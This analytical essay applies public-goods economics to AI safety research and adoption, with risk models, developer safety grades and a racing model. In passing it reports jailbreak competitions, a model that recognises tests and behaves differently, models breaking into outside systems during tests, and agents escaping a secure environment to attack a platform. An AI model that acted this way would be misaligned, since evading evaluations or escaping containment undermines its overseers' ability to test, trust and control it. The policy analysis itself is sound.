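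Blomquist and colleagues give the most specific mapping. They suggest that breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) may be best-shot goods. They class developing safety assessment standards as aggregate effort, and unsafe development as a weakest-link problem because it could endanger everyone wherever it happens. They give each suggestion only a few sentences, and the one about standards is doubtful.

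A standard differs from most summation goods because a second one can make things worse. Barrett treats standards as a coordination problem, in which each country wants to do what the others do. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 because its neighbours already did. If ten countries each write their own standard for testing AI models, developers have to run ten sets of tests. The tests that people write and run under a common standard do add up. Blomquist and colleagues compare standard-setting with the control of ozone-destroying chemicals, but the success of that effort depended on countries giving up the chemicals, which is closer to mutual restraint.

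The table gives the rule that seems to fit each stage best.

| Stage | Closest rule | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering a method | Best-shot or better-shot | Some progress consists of many small improvements |
| Testing it widely | Summation | Tests can share a blind spot, and finding a flaw doesn't fix it |
| Adapting it to a model | None, because the result is mostly private | Developers that build on the same model can share the work |
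| Adopting it | Weaker-link | Some attackers seek out the least careful developer |
| Refraining from dangerous development | Weakest-link | Smaller harms add up across projects |

### Programmers, testers and architects

Software engineers divided their work in a similar way long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review in Science, Anderson and Moore point out that a single program can follow all three rules. Correct code may depend on the minimum effort, because one careless programmer can introduce a hole that lets attackers in. Testing may depend on the sum of efforts, because each tester can find holes that the others missed. Security may also depend on the best effort, such as that of an architect whose one good design serves the whole product. Varian found that adding people makes a system more reliable under summation and less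 reliable under weakest-link, so Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers.

The roles carry over fairly well to AI. The people who discover safety methods resemble the architect, outside evaluators resemble the testers, and frontier developers resemble the programmers, since a serious mistake by any one of them may be enough to cause harm. But nobody hires or dismisses the world's AI developers the way a software manager hires and dismisses programmers. Governments can follow the advice about testers by paying for more outside evaluators, but to follow the advice about programmers, they would have to regulate companies or negotiate with other states.

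### Discovering a method

Of the stages, discovery best fits the best-shot rule. Once one team has published a method that works, the world gains nothing when a second team discovers the same method. Rival methods still have some value, as the two polio vaccines did, so the better-shot rule is usually more accurate.

The best-shot rule fits best when knowledge is discrete. Barrett distinguishes discrete knowledge, such as how to make a new vaccine, from knowledge that people build up gradually through practice. Trout notes that nobody yet knows what mix of incremental and more fundamental research AI safety will need. If most of the progress is incremental, the leading laboratory's results will depend on hundreds of small contributions from elsewhere, and discovery will look more like summation.

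Even Blomquist and colleagues' two examples of best-shot research may differ in this respect. Formal verification is lumpy, because a proof with a missing step proves nothing. Progress looks gradual in their other example, robustness, which means that a model keeps behaving properly when its inputs are unusual or hostile. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), developers' defences against hostile prompts are useful, but users can still get frontier models to perform harmful tasks. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, contributed to that document.

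One capable producer may also choose the wrong problems. In Barrett's account, a country will probably develop a vaccine alone if its own benefit exceeds the cost, as it did for the United States with polio. The American vaccines also protected the rest of the world because other countries had the same disease. But that condition doesn't hold for diseases that affect only poor countries, and in 2000 only about 10% of global health research money went to the diseases that made up 90% of the burden on the world's poorest people.

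AI safety probably has problems that, like tropical diseases in medicine, matter less to the countries that lead the research than to others. Bengio and colleagues list evaluating safety across many languages as an unsolved problem. A company that earns most of its money from English speakers has limited reason to find out whether its safeguards work in Hausa or Khmer, although Nigeria or Cambodia might care a good deal. So countries that could rely on someone else to do the main research may still need to pay for research on problems the leader doesn't have.

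### Testing it widely

In 2025, participants in a public competition found more than 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in use. No single laboratory would probably have thought of them all. The competition, which Bengio and colleagues cite, is good evidence that many people can contribute to testing and that their findings add up.

However, even when findings add up, safety may not rise in proportion. Anderson and Moore describe an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that if a program has very many flaws, removing one hardly reduces an attacker's chance of finding another. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each flaw. With ten flaws, the attacker finds at least one 65% of the time, and fixing half of them reduces this to 41%. With a thousand flaws, the attacker is still virtually certain to find one after half are fixed, and nearly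 all the benefit comes from fixing the last few dozen.

The 60,000 exploits suggest that AI models are closer to the second case. But they may come from far fewer underlying weaknesses, so one fix could stop thousands of exploits. Finding that fix would be a discovery, and the long list of failures would help researchers make it by showing what the exploits have in common.

Experience with ordinary software is more encouraging than Rescorla's argument. Anderson and Moore report that in FreeBSD, a widely used operating system, different people tended to find the same flaws. In the code that programmers had left unchanged, the rate of new discoveries fell over six years, evidently because there were fewer flaws left to find. AI developers replace their models far more often than every six years, so testers may have to start again before they come close to finding all the flaws.

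Summation also fails when the tests share a blind spot. Some frontier models can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded for this reason that its tests of one Claude model couldn't give reliable evidence that the model was aligned. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a hundred more tests of the same kind will give the same false reassurance. One test that the model can't recognise would give better evidence than all of them, so designing tests is closer to best-shot, while running them is closer to summation.

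### Adapting it to a particular model

Engineers usually have to adapt a published method to a new model's training, its tools and the product around it. This work lowers the risk from that model but does little directly for other developers' models, so it is mostly a private good and none of the three rules applies to it. Everyone benefits from the work, but only because it makes that developer's model less dangerous.

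This stage can also exclude countries that had free access to the research. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the specialised expertise needed to implement safety practices may be scarce. A company that employs nobody who can apply a paper will get little use from it, even if it is free to read.

Adapting a safety method to a model becomes a public good when several developers start from that model. If one team adapts a method to a popular open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and releases the result, every company that builds on the model can use it. A fund for adaptation would get more for its money from this work than from adapting methods to a model that only one company can use.

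### Adopting it

Total risk depends on every developer's hazard, and the careless ones contribute most to it, so adoption follows a weaker-link rule. Bengio and colleagues suggest that adoption is already the main problem in some areas. They write that existing methods, such as monitoring and testing with hostile prompts, could probably have prevented some recent incidents ("many" in their executive summary) if developers had used them. On child safety, they consider the science comparatively mature and see the main obstacles as adoption, standardisation and safeguards that are too easy to remove. These claims rest on expert judgement rather than a count of incidents.

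Whether a method spreads depends partly on whether it benefits early adopters. Anderson and Moore discuss security technologies that protect a user only if many others adopt them too, which can leave everyone waiting for others to start. SSH, for logging in to a distant computer securely, and IPsec, for protecting traffic between networks, did spread. Each gave a company some benefit even if no one else used it, so companies could adopt them one at a time. Secure versions of the internet's addressing and routing systems offered less to early adopters and were still struggling to spread in 2006.

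Some AI safety methods, like SSH, benefit whoever adopts them, whatever others do. Customers hesitate to use AI agents, which act on their own, because they worry about reliability and security, so a developer that solves these problems can sell more. A method that only makes a rare catastrophe less likely has no such advantage. Barrett adds that an agreement can sometimes make adoption self-sustaining, because once enough countries have adopted a technology, it is in the others' interest to follow. That could happen with a common format for reporting incidents, but it is hard to see why it would happen with a precaution that slows a product down.

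For developers, deliberate misuse resembles the "weakest target" game, which *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds to the three standard ones. In this game, the attacker harms only the least protected player. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will likewise choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so the developers of the other models avoid the scandal. Each developer therefore has a reason to be slightly stricter than the laxest one, but no reason to help the laxest one improve. For the victims of the attack, the weakest-link rule still applies, because the criminal needs only one model that will provide the help.

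### Refraining from dangerous development

Mutual restraint describes *what* people contribute and leaves open how their contributions combine, so it isn't a fourth aggregation rule. Barrett's examples show that restraint can follow different rules. Countries protect the ozone layer by not releasing certain chemicals, and the rule is summation because a tonne not released in Brazil is worth as much as a tonne not released in Belgium. Preserving antibiotics by not overusing them is weakest-link, because if doctors in one country prescribe carelessly, resistant bacteria can develop there and spread to all the others.

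Dangerous AI development is more like antibiotic resistance if a single project could cause a catastrophe. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, lists among the common arguments for AI governance that a minority of decision makers, perhaps even well-intentioned ones, might be enough to cause a disaster. In that case, even if nine out of ten developers held back, everyone would still be exposed to the tenth. The ozone rule is a better fit for lesser harms, such as fraud, because each project that holds back reduces the damage.

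Disease eradication, one possible model for restraint, has succeeded once under the weakest-link rule, with smallpox. The campaign cost about $100 million more than continuing to control the disease would have, and it saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Barrett puts the ratio of benefits to costs at 459 to 1. Even so, the campaign nearly failed, partly because voluntary contributions were so small.

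Restraint in AI would be harder than eradicating smallpox. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had the most to gain from joining, because it could finish the job and stop vaccinating for good. But if every other developer gives up a dangerous but profitable kind of AI, the last one can take the whole market by refusing. In de Neufville and Baum's terms, interests converge as eradication nears completion but diverge as restraint spreads. The exception is a developer that believes the system would probably destroy it along with everyone else, which would want to refrain whatever the others did.

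Shared research can still help with this stage. Developers that disagree about which systems are too dangerous to build can't easily agree not to build them, and evidence on that question is a public good. Bengio and colleagues also call for research on hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing secrets. One team could invent such a device for everyone, but every party to the agreement would have to install it.

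### Knowledge and adoption in one model

A small model can join these stages together. It is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real developer. Three developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they take no precautions. Let K be the quality of the shared knowledge, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), and let aᵢ be the extent to which developer i adapts and adopts it. Developer i's hazard is then

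hᵢ = 10% × (1 − aᵢK)

Discovery and testing raise K for everyone, while adaptation and adoption raise one developer's aᵢ. If K is 0.8, the first two developers, who adopt everything (a = 1), each have a hazard of 2%, and the third, who adopts little (a = 0.2), has a hazard of 8.4%. As before, the total risk is the chance that at least one developer fails, which is 12.0% if failures are independent.

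| | Scarce knowledge (K = 0.2) | Good knowledge (K = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 23.5% | 12.0% |
| K rises by 0.15 | 20.7% | 9.0% |
| Third developer's adoption rises to 0.8 | 22.5% | 7.4% |
| Both | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| Third developer refrains entirely | 15.4% | 4.0% |

Better research lowers the total risk more than better adoption does when knowledge is scarce, but less when knowledge is good. Research lowers it by roughly 3 percentage points in both columns. Adoption lowers it by only 1.0 point when knowledge is scarce, because adopting a poor method achieves little, and by 4.6 points when knowledge is good. The two are equally useful when K is about 0.53.

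The model doesn't include the resources each step requires, so it can't show which is the better use of them. Raising adoption from 0.2 to 0.8 might be far harder than raising K by 0.15. But without a change in adoption, even perfect knowledge would leave the third developer's hazard, and therefore the total, at 8%. That is worse than the 7.4% total that existing knowledge would achieve if the third developer used most of it.

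Knowledge and adoption also make each other more valuable. At K = 0.8, increasing both lowers the risk by 8.6 points, more than the 7.6-point sum of the separate gains. A fund that pays only for research therefore has an interest in how many developers use the results.

Refraining works differently because it needs no method. If the third developer stops, the total falls by about 8 points in either column. If one of the careful developers stops, it falls by 6.7 points when knowledge is scarce but only 1.8 when knowledge is good. Refraining by careful developers is therefore most useful early, before there are good methods for them to adopt. The model optimistically assumes that nobody takes over the work of a developer that stops.

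### What would break the model

The model's most questionable assumption is the single K, which treats a method that works for one developer as working equally well for all. Bengio and colleagues describe an important exception. Developers of closed models can train them to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor how people use them. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards and use the model without oversight. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to undo, and it has to happen before release.

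Suppose the third developer releases its weights, and that the shared methods have a quality of 0.8 for the other two developers but only 0.2 for the third. The total risk is then 13.2%. Raising the third developer's adoption to 0.8 lowers it to 12.0%, a reduction of 1.2 percentage points instead of 4.6. The third developer lacks methods that would work for it, which can be mistaken for carelessness. There are two best-shot goods, one for closed models and one for open ones, and a laboratory that builds only closed models has little reason to supply the one for open models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so research on methods for open models is needed soon.

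The model also treats K and a as independent, although many safety methods make a product slower, more expensive or less capable, and developers are less willing to adopt those. A research programme starting from K = 0.8 could produce either of two results. The first is a more effective method with large drawbacks of this kind. It raises K to 0.95 for the two careful developers, while the third keeps using a little of the old method, and the total falls from 12.0% to 9.3%. The second is no more effective than the old method, but its drawbacks are so small that the third developer raises its adoption to 0.8. This lowers the total further, to 7.4%, but a prize for the most effective method would go to the team that produced the first.

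Finally, the model assumes that a method reliably removes a fixed share of the danger, K. A method with a K of 0.8 could instead have an 80% chance of working perfectly and a 20% chance of not working at all for any developer. The average risk hardly changes, at 11.8%, but the risk is 8% if the method works and 27% if it fails. If testers could discover the failure in time, and all three developers then held back, the average would drop to 6.4%. Testing would therefore be worth far more than in the original model, if developers were willing to act on a bad result.

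## Whether the least careful developer sets the level of safety

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". This weakest-link rule holds only if two premises are true. Developers must differ widely in how careful they are, because otherwise the weakest is hardly worse than the rest, and the others must be unable to contain the damage when one developer fails.

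### How far apart developers are

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a voluntary survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, which cover 37 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. A C is worth 2 points and an F is worth 0. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas.

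| | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | C− | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

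Eight of these companies also had grades in the previous edition, from December 2025. Four of those grades have since fallen, and only Meta's has risen.

Grades vary widely overall but much less in existential safety, which concerns a company's plans for keeping control of far more capable systems. The best grade there is a D+, so even if the six companies with an F caught up with the leaders, no company would score higher than that. For the most serious risks, the Index is better evidence that all nine companies fall short than that a careless few are holding back the rest.

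A company's practices are also only indirect evidence of how dangerous its models are. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, so a careful company that shared little would score poorly on them. Testing the models directly avoids this problem. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. The safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, although Google DeepMind ranks third of nine in the Index.

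Newer models differ too. The security company Gray Swan publishes test results for each new release in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A single attempt gets past the safeguards against chemical weapons 1.4% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. That is a fourfold difference between two of the three companies with the best grades.

FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, built entirely from defences that other developers already use. So the developers whose safeguards failed needed to adopt existing defences rather than discover new ones.

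### Safety frameworks on paper and in practice

A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and responding if it finds them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined later. By 2025, twelve companies had published a framework. Of the nine companies in the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have one, and the Future of Life Institute urges the other four to publish a full one.

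Counting the developers that follow their frameworks is harder, because many frameworks leave unclear what would break them. The Index's reviewers found that some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At xAI, they found no procedure that connects a breach of the company's thresholds to a decision about release. Outside checks may soon be more common, because the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

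Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This makes the weakest-link rule partly self-fulfilling, since if a careful developer drops its precautions because a rival has none, the least careful company sets the level of safety for both.

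### How close open-weight models are

A careless developer far behind the frontier might not matter much. But the best open-weight models are only months behind, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both sources' estimates leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released, so the leaders' true lead is probably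 longer.

Open models seem to be further behind in cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of 6 to 7 months for a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The two used different tests, so it isn't clear whether the gap is still narrowing.

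The safeguards on these models are much further behind than their capabilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the newer model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI also found weak safeguards in the earlier model. Better safeguards would not help much, because users can strip them from an open model for a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on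 the Chinese Communist Party.

The chairs found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites their report's figure that an assistant Airbnb built on Alibaba's models handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. Much of the use is hard to trace, and the report's three case studies can't show what share of the market these models have, but traffic figures suggest that it is substantial. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

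Most of this use is harmless to everyone else. An assistant that answers questions about a holiday booking doesn't weaken another company's safeguards. The danger comes from the few people who download the same weights to do harm.

### Failures at the most careful companies

All four of the companies at the top of the Index had serious failures in 2026, although their rankings might suggest that they were less likely to. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September assessment, it blamed a misconfigured test environment but also judged that the models had behaved recklessly. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had done the same. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott,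 Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI's agents also got out of a supposedly secure internal environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

These companies may look harder for problems and disclose them more readily. A low-graded company could have had similar incidents without noticing or disclosing them. But the leaders also build the most capable systems and test them heavily, so they have more opportunities to fail. For example, a careful company that runs 100 risky experiments, each with a 0.1% chance of going badly wrong, is more likely to have at least one failure (9.5%) than a careless company that runs five, each with a 1% chance (4.9%).

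OpenAI's decision about another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is more encouraging. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. OpenAI acted on the test results at some commercial cost, but this kind of check protects only the public release. The other incidents happened during testing, too early for a decision about release to prevent them. The Future of Life Institute has recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely, instead of afterwards.

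The first premise is true of safeguards against misuse, where developers differ widely. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because even the best developers have not shown that they can reliably control their own systems.

### Whether stronger systems can contain weaker ones

The best-known argument against the second premise is in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak. He gives the example of North Korea, which could perhaps have ruled the world 200 years ago with its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, but today is poor and isolated because other countries are far stronger. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, so a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed, but one among many might not.

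Barak treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence. Some of it goes to attackers, some to defenders and the rest to ordinary business. Police forces and armies keep order today because they have far more resources than criminals and terrorists. If AI multiplies both sides' resources by a similar factor, the defenders keep their advantage. Barak also expects the resources needed for an attack to rise faster than its scale, so that killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing them in many small attacks. If the safe systems are ahead, they will discover each dangerous technology first and have time to prepare for it.

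If Barak is right, containment makes safety closer to a best-shot good. Suppose defenders contain a share c of all failures, so that each developer's hazard falls from h to (1 − c)h. Without containment, the three developers in the earlier example, with hazards of 1%, 1% and 10%, had a total risk of 11.8%. If defenders contain 90% of failures, the total is 1.2%. It falls to 0.7% if the careless developer then halves its hazard, or to 0.6% if the defenders instead halve the share they miss. One strong defender can therefore reduce risk slightly more than reforming the least careful developer would, and can do so without anyone else's permission.

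Barak's critics replied that defenders would need to succeed against every dangerous technology, and that each new one adds another chance of failure. If there are ten such technologies and defenders have a 95% chance of stopping each, there is a 40% chance that they fail to stop at least one. This assumes the outcomes are independent, but a defender able to stop one technology might well be able to stop the others, which would lower the figure. Even so, a single failure is enough if the damage is irreversible, as with extinction, and safety is then closer to a weakest-link good again.

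Defences can also be possible in principle but come too late. People today might deflect an asteroid with a few years' warning, but people in 1825 could have done nothing. If AI compresses decades of invention into a few years, societies might have to build many defences at once. Some critics add that the first system to improve itself rapidly could become unbeatable before anyone had a second one to oppose it. Barak's argument therefore holds only if the safe systems have far more resources than the unsafe ones and enough time to use them.

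Defenders also need AI systems that they can trust. Critics point out that advanced AI systems may be much more alike than people are, because developers train them by similar methods and can copy one system many times. A flaw that makes a careless developer's system dangerous might then also exist in the system meant to stop it. This became more plausible in 2026, when models from several leading companies misbehaved in similar ways within a few months.

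The American think tank CNAS (2026) objects to a different part of the relative view, arguing that governments should judge Chinese AI systems by what they can do and not just by how far behind they are. This makes sense for any ability that is dangerous at a fixed level. A model that can help an amateur make a weapon doesn't become harmless because a better model exists, unless somebody has used the better model to build a defence.

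### How long a head start lasts

Cybersecurity is the first area where developers have seriously tried containment. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it to trusted defenders instead of releasing it to the public. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and that anyone could download it.

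Suppose, for illustration, that defenders can halve the number of remaining flaws every two months. With a six-month head start, 12.5% of the flaws remain when attackers get a comparable model. With a three-month head start, 35% remain, nearly three times as many. A developer can lengthen the head start by letting defenders use a model before it goes on sale, as Anthropic did, so the lag between public releases doesn't fully determine how much time defenders have.

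However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, using about $1,000 of computing. Until the update arrives, the published fix helps attackers. Barak's older example of slow adoption is MD5, a formula for checking that data has not changed. Experts knew of weaknesses in it in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

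Containment therefore has its own stages. One strong defender can find the flaws for everyone, which makes finding them a best-shot good, but every hospital and bank still has to install the fixes. An organisation that updates late stays exposed and may give attackers a way into its partners' systems. Containment doesn't remove the problem of the least careful party, even in the field where it has the best record.

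### A leader that skips the work

Containment also fails if the strongest system is itself unsafe. A leading developer might know how to build a safe system and still not do it. Suppose the safety work takes three months and a rival is three months behind. Doing the work would use up the developer's whole lead. If it fears the rival, it may skip the work, telling itself that the world is better off if it builds the system first. Good research would not prevent this, because the developer already knows how to make the system safe.

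Time pressure is also dangerous when the methods are nearly right. A technique that worked on one model may need adjusting for the next, more capable one, and a developer in a hurry is less likely to check beforehand. Developers usually discover such problems by trying the technique. With most technologies they can then repair the damage and try again, but they might not get a second attempt with a system that can escape their control.

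The weakened pledges to pause are some evidence that competition has this effect. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who was one of the Index's graders, claims that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against such a broad claim. But that model had visibly failed a test, and a company would find it harder to delay a model that had passed every test just because the tests might be inadequate.

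Security involves the same conflict. If criminals stole the weights of a leading model and published them, attackers would have a system as strong as the defenders', who would lose their head start. But some people who worry about theft still argue that a careful company shouldn't adopt the strictest security on its own, because less careful rivals would overtake it.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

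With ordinary accidents, the least careful developer rarely sets the level of safety for everyone. If a company's assistant gives bad medical advice, the harm falls on the people who use it, and others can protect themselves by choosing a different product, like Brooks's islander, who could build a dyke around his own land. Harms from separate accidents add up, so the rule is closest to summation. The exception is an accident that reaches people who never chose the product, as in the incidents in which models entered other companies' systems.

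Preventing misuse is closer to a weakest-link good, since attackers seek out the weakest safeguards. Monitoring makes a large difference because, as Barak observes, an attacker needs to get past a model's refusals only once but has to escape detection every time. Suppose each attempt has a 5.7% chance of success, the figure for Gemini 4 Neon, and that attempts are independent. An attacker with 50 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding. If the developer catches a fifth of the failed attempts and permanently bans the attacker, the chance falls to 23%, and planning more attempts would not raise it. Developers cannot monitor open-weight models this way, so good monitoring elsewhere will tend to push attackers towards them.

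How much the least careful developer determines everyone's safety depends on the kind of attack. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days, using a tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. Banks can repair their systems after a breach and install better defences, so a strong defender can limit the damage from cyberattacks. Defending against a new disease is harder because vaccines take months to make and distribute, and deaths are irreversible. For biological misuse, the capable model with the weakest safeguards therefore comes much closer to setting the level of safety for everyone.

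For loss of control, what matters most is how capable the failing system is compared with the rest. Barak's argument is strongest when the system comes from a developer well behind the leaders, since the leaders have better systems with which to detect and stop it. If the leader loses control of its own best system, nobody has a stronger one to stop it with. The rule is then close to weakest-link, but only among the few developers at the front. A D+ in existential safety at Anthropic or OpenAI could be more dangerous than an F at Mistral, and the number of developers whose care matters this much will grow if the others catch up.

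## How rival developers respond to shared safety research

The calculations so far took each developer's speed as fixed, so better safety research only reduced hazards. But developers choose their speed partly based on how dangerous the work is, so a better safety method can lead them to work faster.

### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety improvement has made each step less dangerous. A driver with better brakes may drive faster and end up somewhat safer than before, no safer, or less safe.

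The effect of safety research on the chance of disaster depends on how much a company gains from extra speed. Suppose a company developing at speed s gains ln s, has an h × s chance of causing a disaster, and would lose 10 if it did. It speeds up until the marginal gain from speed, 1/s, equals the marginal expected loss, 10h. If h is 5%, it chooses a speed of 2 and has a 10% chance of disaster. If new research halves h, the company doubles its speed to 4, and the chance is still 10%.

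If the benefits of speed level off sooner, less of the safety gain disappears. With a benefit of −2/s, the company again starts at a speed of 2, but halving h raises its speed only to 2.8. The chance of disaster falls to 7.1% instead of 5%, so the extra speed cancels about 41% of the safety gain. The company is better off in both cases, because it chose the extra speed, but the rest of the world is safer only in the second.

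### Three labs and one shared hazard

Gan (2026) modelled how competing AI companies respond to shared safety research in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three identical labs race through a period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. With this split, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both of these figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses them as a scenario, not as estimates.

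Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A slower lab therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer exposed to the risks of its existing models. In Gan's main scenario the first effect is larger, so slowing down reduces risk.

The labs race anyway, for two reasons. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' stakes, but each lab counts only the loss of its own, which is a third of the damage. A one-year lead also multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to a commercial prize by 2.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure outside the model, where a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

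Gan combines these motives into a hurdle, which is how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. With N labs, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake (a half). For three labs the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, of which the prize accounts for 7.5. If a common rule set one speed for everybody, no lab could gain a lead, and the labs would count the damage to one another in full. The hurdle would then be only 0.25%.

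Under the best common rule, the risk is 6% instead of 75%, but the labs achieve this by almost stopping capability research. They put 0.06% of their computing power into it, and the period lasts 69 months. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the risk would be 47%, which is probably a more realistic estimate of what an agreement might achieve in this scenario.

### How much of the gain the race gives back

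Suppose safety research becomes 25% more productive, for example because the labs share a better research programme. If the labs kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. The table shows this and Gan's other cases. The fourth column gives the risk after the labs change their speed.

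| Productivity of safety research | Risk at unchanged speed | Capability research after labs respond | Risk after labs respond | Gain given back | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% | – | 7.4% |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% | – | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% | 26% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% | 34% | 4.3% |
| 2 times | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% | 29% | 3.5% |

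Across the three improvements, faster racing offsets 26% to 34% of the gain. Better safety research still helps a good deal, but a fund that assumed developers would not speed up would overestimate the benefit by about a third to a half.

The first row shows that less productive safety research wouldn't slow the labs down. They would learn too little from a month's delay to justify waiting, so they would race as fast as they can. When the research is more productive, they learn more each month, but there is less danger left to remove. A month's delay is worth most to a racing lab when productivity is close to the baseline, and labs speed up if productivity moves far in either direction. Withholding safety research to keep developers cautious would therefore backfire in this model.

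More safety spending has a similar effect to more productive research. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety and speed stayed the same, the risk would be roughly 46%, according to the model's formulas. But the labs respond by moving all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk is 53.6%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share gives a risk of 4.1%.

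The percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that split. If the race takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces it. Gan also left income from customers out of the labs' goals, although real companies would hesitate to take every processor away from their customers. The direction of the effect is more believable than the 26% to 34% figure.

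### What a limit on speed would change

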